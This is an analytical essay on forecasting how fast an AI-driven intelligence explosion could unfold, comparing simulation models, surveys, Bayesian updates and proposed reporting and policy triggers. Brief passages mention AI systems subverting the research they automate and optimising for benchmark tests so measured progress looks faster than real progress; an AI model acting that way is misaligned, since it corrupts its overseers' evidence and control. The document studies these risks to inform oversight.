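Davidson and Houlden simulate takeoffs that start at full automation, with hardware fixed. They put distributions on four numbers, including p, the effect of extra research labour on the pace of progress.

| Parameter | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| r, adjusted for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
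| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Efficiency ceiling (factors of ten) | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The first three distributions are log-uniform, so two ranges are equally likely if their upper ends are the same multiple of their lower ends. For example, r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6.

The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when a company first deploys AI that can do all of its research. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey in which five AI researchers gave estimates for AI progress as a whole that ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the mean was 14. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of AI progress to software, they double these figures to get 10 and 28 for software alone. Interviews for *AI 2027* implied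 a speed-up of 21, and a simple economic model gave 15.

Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, which is lower than all four figures. They reasoned that weaker AI systems would have found many of the easiest improvements before full automation. Their reasoning is sensible, but the size of the reduction is a guess.

The table compares their results with a much simpler calculation, in which progress continues at a constant pace after the initial speed-up and never reaches a ceiling.

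| Outcome | Full simulation | Constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The constant-pace figures depend only on the distribution of the initial speed-up. If software supplies half of normal progress, it has to improve six times as fast as usual to deliver three years of progress in one year. A log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32 gives a 60% probability of a speed-up above 6. Ten years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of at least 20, which has a probability of 17%. Davidson and Houlden round these first two results to 60% and 20%.

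The close match for one year is partly a coincidence, because in the full simulation some takeoffs accelerate while others slow down or approach the ceiling. But the match still means that the best-known results would look almost the same if r and the ceiling had no effect. Both matter much more for the chance of a takeoff that lasts only a few months.

The chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up also follows from a chosen range. A log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 puts 58% of its weight above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden reached its median of 1.2 by starting with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and making five adjustments, which first raised the estimate to about 4 and then lowered it.

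One of these adjustments accounts for more efficient training also making AI more capable. Small machine learning experiments suggested multiplying r by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden used 2. With 1.7, the median r would be about 1.0 and the chance of acceleration 51%. With 2.5, they would be 1.5 and 68%. These differences come from this adjustment alone, and the other four are no better established.

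Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently, although both depend on λ and on labour's weight in research. They considered drawing the underlying exponents instead, but decided that their best evidence was about r. So if a simulation draws a high p, β must also be high to keep r at its drawn value. Drawing r directly is a reasonable way to treat data that determine a ratio better than its parts.

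Davidson and Houlden also tested two variations. In one, companies use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, so that training doesn't delay progress. This barely changed the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but they had also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away, because these simulations start earlier. They suspect that these new inputs caused the increase.

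### Precise calculations with guessed inputs

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs justified. The critic said the technical terms, simulation and forty pages of analysis could make readers think the forecast had much more evidence behind it than it did. Much of the estimate of the initial speed-up came from guesses by five employees of AI companies, and the critic argued that most readers would not study the paper closely enough to notice this.

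Davidson replied that the model takes only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it covers each input from several angles. He said the simulation gave him a better idea of what his guesses implied and let other people replace them with their own. He agreed that it was a mistake to describe the paper as an estimate of "exactly" how big an explosion would be, and removed the word. He also said he had cut some warnings from an earlier draft because reviewers found them excessive.

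Another commenter compared the exercise to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when its side is known only to within 10%, and suggested that a rough guess might be better. The comparison is unfair because the paper rounds its results to one significant figure. A simulation also combines four uncertain numbers more consistently than intuition does. But it can't add information, so running it a million times would make the 57% more precise but no more likely to be right.

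The ranges also leave out some possibilities. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that AI might discover a radically different way to make progress, or that current methods might stop working soon after full automation, so they expect their model to underestimate the chances of both very large and very small explosions.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses different inputs. Its takeoff forecasts depend mainly on three estimates:

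- how much more value the best researchers get from each experiment than median researchers do
- how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The group based the second estimate on how fast AI has moved through the range of human performance on past measures. The group says only some of the model's values are grounded in data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

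If research taste is the only thing that improves after full automation, the three estimates together determine how long each doubling of uplift takes compared with the one before. With the median values, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not produce an explosion. This corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the standard equation with λ at 1. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

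That figure is lower than the 58% from Davidson and Houlden's range, but the two are not directly comparable. Davidson and Houlden express all improvements as an equivalent number of extra parallel researchers, a unit the AI Futures Project considers much less natural than research taste. The AI Futures Project's simulated takeoffs also include better coding and a growing supply of chips, so they can be fast even when taste alone would not make them so.

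The group's earlier model, built for *AI 2027*, was much more aggressive. It used r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different stages, so each doubling took roughly 70% as long as the one before. Only 17% of simulations in the new model are at least that aggressive. The group attributes the lower chance of a fast takeoff mainly to its new framework for estimating the strength of the loop. The forecast changed more than a typical new study of r would have changed it, even though nobody had observed a takeoff in the meantime.

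Lifland then adjusts the model's output by hand. With his parameters, the simulations give a 26% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60%. The three-year adjustment is large because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he thinks could have a substantial effect after a year or so.

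### Changes to the date and changes to takeoff

Data have changed forecasts of when automation will arrive more than forecasts of takeoff speed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group defines full automation of coding as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

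Most of the reasons were about METR's time horizon. New models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had previously thought that coding automation would require AI to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he reduced this to one year. The takeoff parameters hardly changed, though Kokotajlo's small adjustments made his predicted takeoffs slightly faster.

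Data about the date of automation can still affect the takeoff forecast if the model assumes the two are correlated. The AI Futures Project assumes that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably improves quickly at research taste too. Among the December simulations in which superhuman coding arrives in 2027, 35% have a loop stronger than the one in *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all simulations. Evidence for earlier automation therefore makes a fast takeoff look more likely, even if it contains no direct information about r, the compute bottleneck or the ceiling.

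Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation is right. If automation comes later, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make takeoff faster. A forecaster who found this argument stronger would reverse the correlation and treat evidence for early automation as evidence for a slower takeoff.

Later in 2026, the group made two changes that did affect takeoff directly. The first corrected an omission from its takeoff model by simulating the time needed to train a new AI model before a company can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The second was a response to data on the strength of the loop. After early results from a test of AI's research taste, Lifland assumed that taste improves faster with effective compute and that good taste is worth more.

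In December, Kokotajlo had said he did not expect much evidence about takeoff speed over the following year. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values. The early results on research taste are a partial exception, but interpreting them still requires a model that turns a test score into a speed of progress.

### Surveys of forecasters

Surveys are another way to combine judgements. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey on how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. If effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, tripling that rate would mean thousandfold growth a year, or three years of progress at the current pace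 in one.

Davidson and Houlden's 57% assumes that full automation has already happened, which may partly explain why it is so much higher than the survey's forecasts. Suppose a tripling could happen only after full automation, and would then have a 57% chance. The experts' 20% would imply a 35% chance that full automation comes early enough, and the superforecasters' 8% would imply 14%. But an expert could also reach 20% by giving early automation an 80% chance and a tripling after it a 25% chance. That expert would disagree strongly about takeoff with one who chose 35% and 57%, but both would give the survey the same answer.

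In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. His forecast covers only when AI will have that ability, so even someone who expects the resulting self-improvement to slow down could agree with it. To learn about takeoff speed, researchers would have to survey people on how much progress they expect in the first year after full automation, with and without more chips.

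The wording of questions can also change the answers a lot. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. The questions differ, but a 69-year gap is hard to justify. The five researchers in Davidson and Houlden's evidence gave answers almost three times as high when they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately. Surveying more people would not remove such an effect, since it can push all their answers in the same direction.

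### A worked update on r

A simplified example shows how far studies of r could change a forecast. Suppose r is either 0.8 (a fizzle) or 1.4 (an explosion), and a forecaster considers the two equally likely. Each study measures r with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.42, so its 90% interval is about 1.4 wide, slightly narrower than the one for computer vision in the historical estimates.

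If a study finds a value x, the likelihood ratio in favour of 1.4 is

exp[0.6 · (x − 1.1) / 0.42²]

The 0.6 is the distance between the two hypotheses, and 1.1 is their midpoint. A measurement above 1.1 favours the explosion, and one below it favours the fizzle. If r is 1.4, a typical estimate will be close to 1.4, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8. The forecaster's odds on the explosion then move from even to about 3 to 1, a probability of 73%.

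Three independent studies that each estimate r at 1.4 would multiply the odds by 2.8 three times, raising them to about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. Real estimates would vary. If r is 1.4, a single study has a 24% chance of estimating it below 1.1, which would favor the wrong hypothesis. The average of three studies has an 11% chance of falling below 1.1.

This progress depends on the studies' errors being independent. Suppose r is 1.4 but every study is biased downward by 0.3, perhaps because they all use the same inflated figures for the growth of research effort. Their results would scatter around 1.1, midway between the hypotheses. If r were 0.8 and every study were biased upward by 0.3, the results would look the same. More studies would narrow the estimate around 1.1 but would not show which hypothesis was true.

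A forecaster who ignored the shared bias and treated the errors as independent would do worse than one who learned nothing. After 20 such studies, the forecaster would have a 50% chance of reaching odds of more than 70 to 1, and those odds would favour the wrong hypothesis as often as the right one. With a slightly larger bias, more studies would usually make the forecaster more confident in the wrong answer.

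A more careful forecaster would allow for an error of unknown direction that the studies share. The table gives the typical odds in favour of 1.4 when the studies average 1.4, first with independent errors alone and then with an added shared error with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Number of studies | Independent errors only | With a possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
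| 3 | 21 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 27,000 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 7.4 to 1 |

The right-hand column is closer to the real situation because studies of r use many of the same estimates of software progress and similar counts of papers. A shared error of 0.3 is also small compared with the corrections for experimental compute and for faster software progress. One study that removed a shared error, such as a randomized trial of research budgets, could be more informative than many more studies of the same historical data.

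### What an update leaves unsettled

Forecasters who start far apart will still disagree widely after seeing evidence this weak. Suppose a sceptic gives r = 1.4 a 10% chance, an optimist gives it 90%, and both see three studies whose estimates of r average 1.4 but might share an error. The sceptic moves to 27% and the optimist to 97%. Even unlimited studies of the same kind would leave the sceptic at 45%. Both are applying Bayes' rule correctly, so continued disagreement doesn't show that someone is ignoring the evidence.

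Forecasters' priors are hard to check. Some forecasters think first of other technologies, in which diminishing returns nearly always set in, while others think first of how quickly AI has improved since 2012. Each group could defend a different prior. With a published simulation, a critic can at least see which prior was chosen, replace one number and see how the forecast changes.

Even if the two agreed on r, they could still disagree about takeoff speed. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed-up halves the length of the explosion. Half of their distribution for the initial speed-up is between 4 and 16, so two people who accept the same r, p and ceiling could easily disagree fourfold about how long the explosion lasts. An explosion that lasts six months with a speed-up of 16 would last two years with a speed-up of 4. Historical studies of r provide no direct evidence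 about which speed-up is right.

Both could also be using the wrong equation. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1 in every simulation, so their results don't reflect any uncertainty about it. If ρ is −0.2 and compute's weight is two thirds, unlimited research labour makes software progress at most 7.6 times as fast, unless experiments come to need less compute. That limit would rule out ten years of progress in one year, which requires software to improve 20 times as fast. A forecaster who gave this case a 25% chance and otherwise accepted the simulation would lower the probability of that outcome from 18% to about 14%.

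Uncertainty about the equation also limits how much a forecaster can learn by measuring r. Suppose that, after three studies that may share an error, a forecaster is 77% confident that r is 1.4. The forecaster also thinks there is a 50% chance that better software lets experiments use less compute, so that an explosion needs an r above 1. Otherwise, compute's weight is two thirds, σ is 1, and an explosion needs an r above 3. The chance of an explosion is then 77% of 50%, or about 38%. Knowing for certain that r is 1.4 would raise it only to 50%.

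The 50% can change only if the two equations predict different data. If both fit the historical record equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and a longer record of the same kind would not change the forecaster's weights. The same applies to the choice between the standard equation and Trammell's, which includes a limit on parallel work. In either case, the forecaster would need observations from conditions where the equations' predictions differ, such as very abundant research labour with a fixed supply of chips.

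## Evidence that arrives only during takeoff, and when the dispute could be settled

Research labour would be far more abundant relative to chips during a takeoff than it has ever been. This suggests a pessimistic argument. The takeoff models give similar results at today's levels of labour and compute, and differ mainly at levels that nobody has observed and that AI research would reach only after full automation. So the data that could decide between the models would arrive only once takeoff was under way, when there might be little time to use them.

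### Where the models already differ

The claim that the models agree until takeoff fits the compute bottleneck best. Full automation, as Davidson and Houlden define it, would increase research labour 900-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute, this would multiply the effective research input by about 10 if ρ is −0.2 and by about 88 if ρ is +0.2. If labour only doubled, the effective research input would differ by just 2.4% between the two values of ρ. Trammell's limit on parallel work also has no effect until the number of researchers reaches it.

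The claim is much less accurate for r. Forecasters disagree about r mainly because they disagree about how fast software has improved, how fast research effort has grown, and how much of the improvement depended on a growing supply of chips. These are questions about the past, and companies could answer many of them now from their own records. A large change in the growth of research effort would also make it possible to estimate λ and β separately at today's levels. Better records would not show whether r stays the same once AI systems replace human researchers, so that part of the question has to wait.

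### How far observations can reach before full automation

Partial automation has begun to widen the range of observed inputs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI report that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, labour would have increased roughly fourfold, and the two values of ρ would imply effects on research that differ by about 10%.

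A 10% difference is still too small to detect with current measures of software progress. The assumption behind it is also generous, because agents can do only some of the tasks. OpenAI notes in its report that its compute was also growing and that people still steer the research. Li and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a measure of how OpenAI operates, not as an estimate of research labour.

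Experiments can test a wider range of conditions. For example, if a company cut a team's compute a hundredfold, the predictions from the two values of ρ would differ by almost a factor of three, and a company could try this well before full automation. But testing a small team with very few chips can't show whether a million researchers would duplicate each other's work, or whether they could coordinate on one large project. Evidence about those limits would come mostly from takeoff, unless companies first ran very large groups of agents on problems that the agents could fully solve.

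### Why early acceleration settles little

If software progress became five times as fast when full automation arrived, that wouldn't show that an explosion had begun, because the same jump could happen with r below 1. In the equation that Davidson and Houlden use, the size of the jump depends on how much labour AI adds and on p, which measures how strongly extra labour raises the pace of progress. For example, a 900-fold increase in labour with p at 0.3 makes progress about 7.7 times as fast. The jump doesn't depend on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, but progress accelerates afterwards only if p is larger than β.

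A worked example shows how long an observer would have to wait. It assumes fixed hardware, no compute bottleneck and a distant efficiency ceiling. In the accelerating case, λ − β is 0.39, the value from Chan and colleagues. In the fading case, it is −0.20, chosen for illustration. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months at today's pace and 27 days after a fivefold speed-up.

| Doubling | Accelerating, today's pace | Fading, today's pace | Accelerating, after speed-up | Fading, after speed-up |
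|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 27 days | 27 days |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.2 months | 21 days | 31 days |
| Third | 2.6 months | 5.9 months | 16 days | 36 days |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 6.8 months | 12 days | 42 days |

The growth rates in the two cases differ 1.5-fold after one doubling and 2.3-fold after two. In the accelerating case, the first two doublings take about eight months from today's pace, or 48 days after the speed-up. (The continuous formula gives seven months and six weeks, because it lets the pace rise during the first doubling.)

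After two doublings, progress in the fading case is still 3.8 times as fast as it was before automation. Progress would take about two years to fall back to the old pace, and by then efficiency would have risen about 3,000-fold. Comparing progress before and after automation would therefore show a large acceleration in both cases. An observer would have to compare successive periods after automation to tell them apart.

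The accelerating case leaves little time for this. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a fivefold head start would shorten that to about three and a half months. The first two doublings would take nearly half of those three and a half months.

### Measuring a change in growth

Published estimates of software progress range from threefold to twentyfold a year, a 2.7-fold difference in growth rates. Much of this spread comes from differences in method, so a measure whose error stays the same could still detect a 1.5-fold or 2.3-fold change. If a company's index always shows 60% of the true growth rate, the index will still rise by half when the true rate does.

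Random errors also matter less when progress is fast. Suppose a company measures efficiency every month, and each reading is typically off by 10%. At today's pace, efficiency rises by about 17% a month, so the error in one month's measured growth would be nearly as large as the growth itself. After a fivefold speed-up, efficiency would more than double each month, and the same errors would change the measured growth rate by only about 18%. A company with a consistent index could probably separate the two cases after two or three doublings.

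The index would have to measure the same thing throughout. If models approach the maximum score on its underlying tests, measured progress will slow even if real progress does not. If AI systems begin to optimise for those tests, measured progress will speed up even if real progress does not. Either change could be mistaken for evidence about r.

Historical studies estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method would stop working after full automation. With fixed chips, the standard equation then makes research effort proportional to efficiency, so the two grow at the same rate and the estimate is always 1, whatever the true value of r. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the method requires roughly balanced growth, which self-improvement may end, and they list a replacement among their plans for future work. An observer could instead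 plot efficiency's growth rate against its level, both on logarithmic scales. The slope would equal λ − β, which data from balanced growth cannot reveal.

Even perfect measurements might not give a quick answer if progress comes in a few large steps. Li and colleagues study an ideal observer who sees every improvement at the moment it happens and has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating. Improvements arrive at random times, so a few quick ones in a row may be luck. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

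3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. If λ − β is 0.39 and each improvement doubles efficiency, ℓ is 0.27 and the observer needs about eight improvements. By then, nearly 90% of the expected time to the model's explosion would have passed.

Smaller and more frequent improvements would let the observer tell much sooner. If each raised efficiency by 1%, the observer would need about 130 of them, but these would add up to fewer than two doublings and take only about 40% of the expected time. The formula assumes that the observer knows the starting rate and how much it would rise under acceleration, so a real observer would need more data. But acceleration is easier to distinguish from fading than from steady growth. With the exponents in the table, the formula gives about six doublings for large improvements and about one and a half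 for small ones.

### The time between rounds of research

The table also assumes that better software is used in research immediately. Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. A loop that takes one month and doubles efficiency has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it, but with the second loop an observer sees half as many rounds over the same period from which to judge whether the loop is getting stronger.

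A long generation time could make an explosion look like a fizzle at first. Suppose progress has become five times as fast as today, but companies can use their improvements only in new models that take three months to train. Meanwhile, the research workforce stays the same and ideas get harder to find. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, progress would slow to 1.5 times today's pace over those three months, then rise to about 8 times when the new models arrive.

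Real companies could avoid part of this delay because some improvements, such as code that runs existing models more cheaply, don't require training a new model. The pattern would then be less extreme, but to interpret it correctly, an observer would still need to know when each improvement was found and when it began to help with research.

Delay can also hide the start of a self-amplifying process. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research as a feedback loop with a delay and defines a "recursive reproduction number", R. It is the rate at which AI progress makes further research more productive, divided by the rate at which progress makes further research harder. If R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. In the standard equation after full automation, R is the same as r. Close to the threshold,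 these effects grow at a rate of about

v·h·(R − 1) / (1 + v·h·R·τ)

where v is the current pace of progress, h is the rate at which research gets harder, and τ is the delay before an improvement helps with research. The rate is close to zero when R is only slightly above 1. With today's pace, an h of 1.01, an R of 1.1 and a three-month delay, the effects would grow by only about 1% a month. AI progress could cross the threshold without any visible change in the trend.

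Fast progress doesn't prove self-amplification either, since a company can speed up its research by adding chips and staff. Burtsev concludes that researchers have to measure both parts of R over several development cycles, which he hasn't done. His simulations are illustrations, but the conclusion that the transition would be hard to see doesn't depend on their particular numbers, because the growth rate passes smoothly through zero at the threshold.

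Burtsev also shows why one company's data may be insufficient. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gets a further 0.4 from the other's through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but together they would have an R of 1.1, which an auditor who examined each company separately would miss.

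### An earlier search for a test

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed takeoff speeds online and tried to find events before takeoff on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt change near the end, while Christiano expected a smoother acceleration that would already be visible in the wider economy. They found it difficult to agree on a bet because their forecasts for most of the years before the end were similar.

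Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which they differed, whether AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Taken at face value, this result was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so it would move a neutral observer from even odds to about 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

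Even this modest update is mostly about how fast AI was improving at mathematics. Someone could have expected the gold medal and still think r is below 1. A better test would use a quantity the takeoff models predict directly, such as how much a research team slows down after losing 99% of its compute.

### What could settle each question

| Question | Most useful observation | When it could arrive | Who would see it first |
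|---|---|---|---|
| How much past software progress depended on more chips? | Spending records, and old and new algorithms compared at several scales | Now | AI companies |
| How large is λ? | Trials that change staff and compute together | Now, for teams of today's size | Whoever runs the trials |
| Do useful experiments have to grow with the largest models? | Small-scale discoveries retested in large training runs | Before full automation | Companies with the most compute |
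| How severe is the compute bottleneck? | Trials that cut compute, then the size of the initial speed-up | Partly before full automation, then in the weeks after it | AI companies |
| How many researchers can usefully work in parallel? | Results from larger and larger groups of AI agents | Partly before full automation, mostly during takeoff | AI companies |
| Is r above 1 after full automation? | The change in growth over several doublings | Weeks to months after full automation | AI companies |
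| How high is the efficiency ceiling? | Returns that fall across all components of the software | Late in takeoff or afterwards | AI companies |

The initial speed-up would probably be the first decisive observation of takeoff, and it would be stronger evidence about the compute bottleneck than about r. If λ is 1 and the weights are equal, a 900-fold increase in labour makes progress about 5 times as fast with a ρ of −0.4, 10 times with −0.2, 30 times with zero and 88 times with +0.2. These differences are large enough that even a rough index would show them within weeks.

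But a speed-up of about 10 could also mean that ρ is zero and λ is 0.7. A company that had already measured λ could tell the two explanations apart without waiting for more data. Some experiments are therefore worth running now, even if they can't settle anything by themselves, because they would make the first weeks of takeoff much easier to interpret. The company would also need to know how much research labour its AI systems supplied, which is hard to measure if the systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

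Whether r is above 1 would become clear later, after several doublings. The answer could also change, because r has to fall as efficiency approaches the ceiling, and a slowdown before then might be only temporary. The ceiling would be the last of the three numbers to become clear, too late to be of much use for predicting takeoff.

AI companies would see nearly all of this evidence first, because they use new systems for their own research before releasing them. In the accelerating case, the first two doublings could both happen between two public releases. Outsiders would then see one large improvement and could not tell whether progress had sped up or slowed down between the releases.

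### Data requests and reporting

Cunningham and colleagues identify the data that outsiders most need:

- how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies
- how the companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and the running of AI researchers
- how much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

They also ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, because estimates for these models are uncertain. And they would like efficiency measured at several scales, which would help show how much software progress would continue without larger training runs.

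Another request is for total research spending, together with a price index for what the companies buy. Dividing the growth factor of spending by that of prices gives the growth factor of research effort. If spending triples in a year while the average price of research inputs falls by a quarter, research effort has grown fourfold. If software efficiency improved tenfold in the same year, r is about 1.7, but ignoring the fall in prices would give 2.1. No standard price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not, so the companies would have to construct one.

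*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that concern the effects of automation as well as its extent, including how researchers spend their time, incidents in which AI systems subvert the research, and capital's share of research spending. A rising capital share is ambiguous evidence about takeoff because it could mean that AI systems are replacing staff or that experiments are becoming more expensive. These explanations have nearly opposite implications for the compute bottleneck, so a report of this share should separate the compute used to run AI researchers from the compute used for experiments.

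Voluntary reports already cover some of this, but unevenly. Chan and colleagues, in their September article, say that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify what to report. They propose that governments consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors, mainly from companies whose systems are the best at AI research. Some of the information, including spending shares and the severity of each bottleneck, would help estimate how likely an explosion is. Other indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic progress, would help detect its start. The reports would also cover how companies supervise the AI systems that do the research.

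The spending data are the most useful for estimating r before full automation, and the pace of algorithmic progress is the most useful afterwards. An index of the share of research done by AI would reach 100% at full automation, so it could not show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down after that.

Reports would also have to be frequent. In the example with a fivefold speed-up, the first quarter after full automation would contain about five doublings in the accelerating case and just under three in the fading one. A quarterly report would show the difference clearly, but in the accelerating case progress would by then be almost four times as fast as at the start of the quarter. Monthly reports would show the difference earlier, although each would contain less evidence.

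Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of automation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed levels at which these measures would trigger limits. Chan and colleagues concede that it is tricky to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one.

### Decisions before the dispute is settled

If preparation would take longer than the time left once the evidence arrives, that is a reason to start before it arrives. Li and colleagues calculate how early a response would have to start in their model, again assuming that λ − β is 0.39 and that each improvement doubles efficiency. The average time left before the explosion is about 4.2 times the current doubling time of efficiency, but there is a 5% chance that it is less than 2.1 times. To have a 95% chance of being ready, a response that takes a year must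 therefore begin while efficiency still takes at least 5.6 months to double.

Even before full automation, efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months. If full automation brought a fivefold speed-up, a response would have to take less than two months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. These figures assume that the exponents are known and that no delay or ceiling slows progress, so they are closer to a bad case than to a forecast. Still, they show that a year-long response to a fast takeoff would have to start before anyone could observe the takeoff.

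The problem is less severe if r is only slightly above 1. With λ − β at 0.10, the ideal observer would need about 19 doublings to distinguish acceleration from steady growth, but would then have about 18 months left on average, compared with about two months when λ − β is 0.39. The cases that are hardest to identify are therefore also the ones that leave the most time. (Nineteen doublings would take efficiency almost to the lowest ceiling that Davidson and Houlden consider, so such an explosion might end before anyone had confirmed it.)

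Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare in advance and activate their plans as evidence emerges, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Their suggestions include emergency plans, better medical defences against AI-enabled biological threats, and tools for checking whether companies and countries keep to agreements on the pace of AI progress.

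They also acknowledge that acting has drawbacks. Slower AI progress would delay its benefits, possibly including new medical treatments. Governments could abuse the power to restrict research, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. If r turned out to be well below 1, some of these restrictions would have guarded against an explosion that could not have happened.

A growth model can also fit a long record and still predict badly. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead. The takeoff equations are based on a much shorter record, so it would be unwise to base an expensive and irreversible policy on one of them alone.

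But many decisions don't require people to agree on the model. Suppose a precaution would itself do 1 unit of harm but would prevent 10 units in a fast takeoff. It is worth taking if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 10%, so someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% should both support it. If the precaution would prevent only 3 units of harm, the chance has to be above 33%, and only the person at 80% should support it. Better evidence about r and the compute bottleneck is most valuable for decisions like the second example. Reporting requirements are probably closer to the first, because they are a small burden compared with a pause and would also produce some of the missing evidence.

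Governments and companies could agree in advance on what would trigger the more expensive measures. A trigger based on acceleration after full automation would avoid restricting a takeoff that was already fading, but it could come too late in a fast one. It also would not be set off by the fading case in the example, where efficiency still rises about 3,000-fold in two years. A trigger based on the pace of progress would take effect within weeks in both cases, but would sometimes restrict research that was about to slow down by itself.
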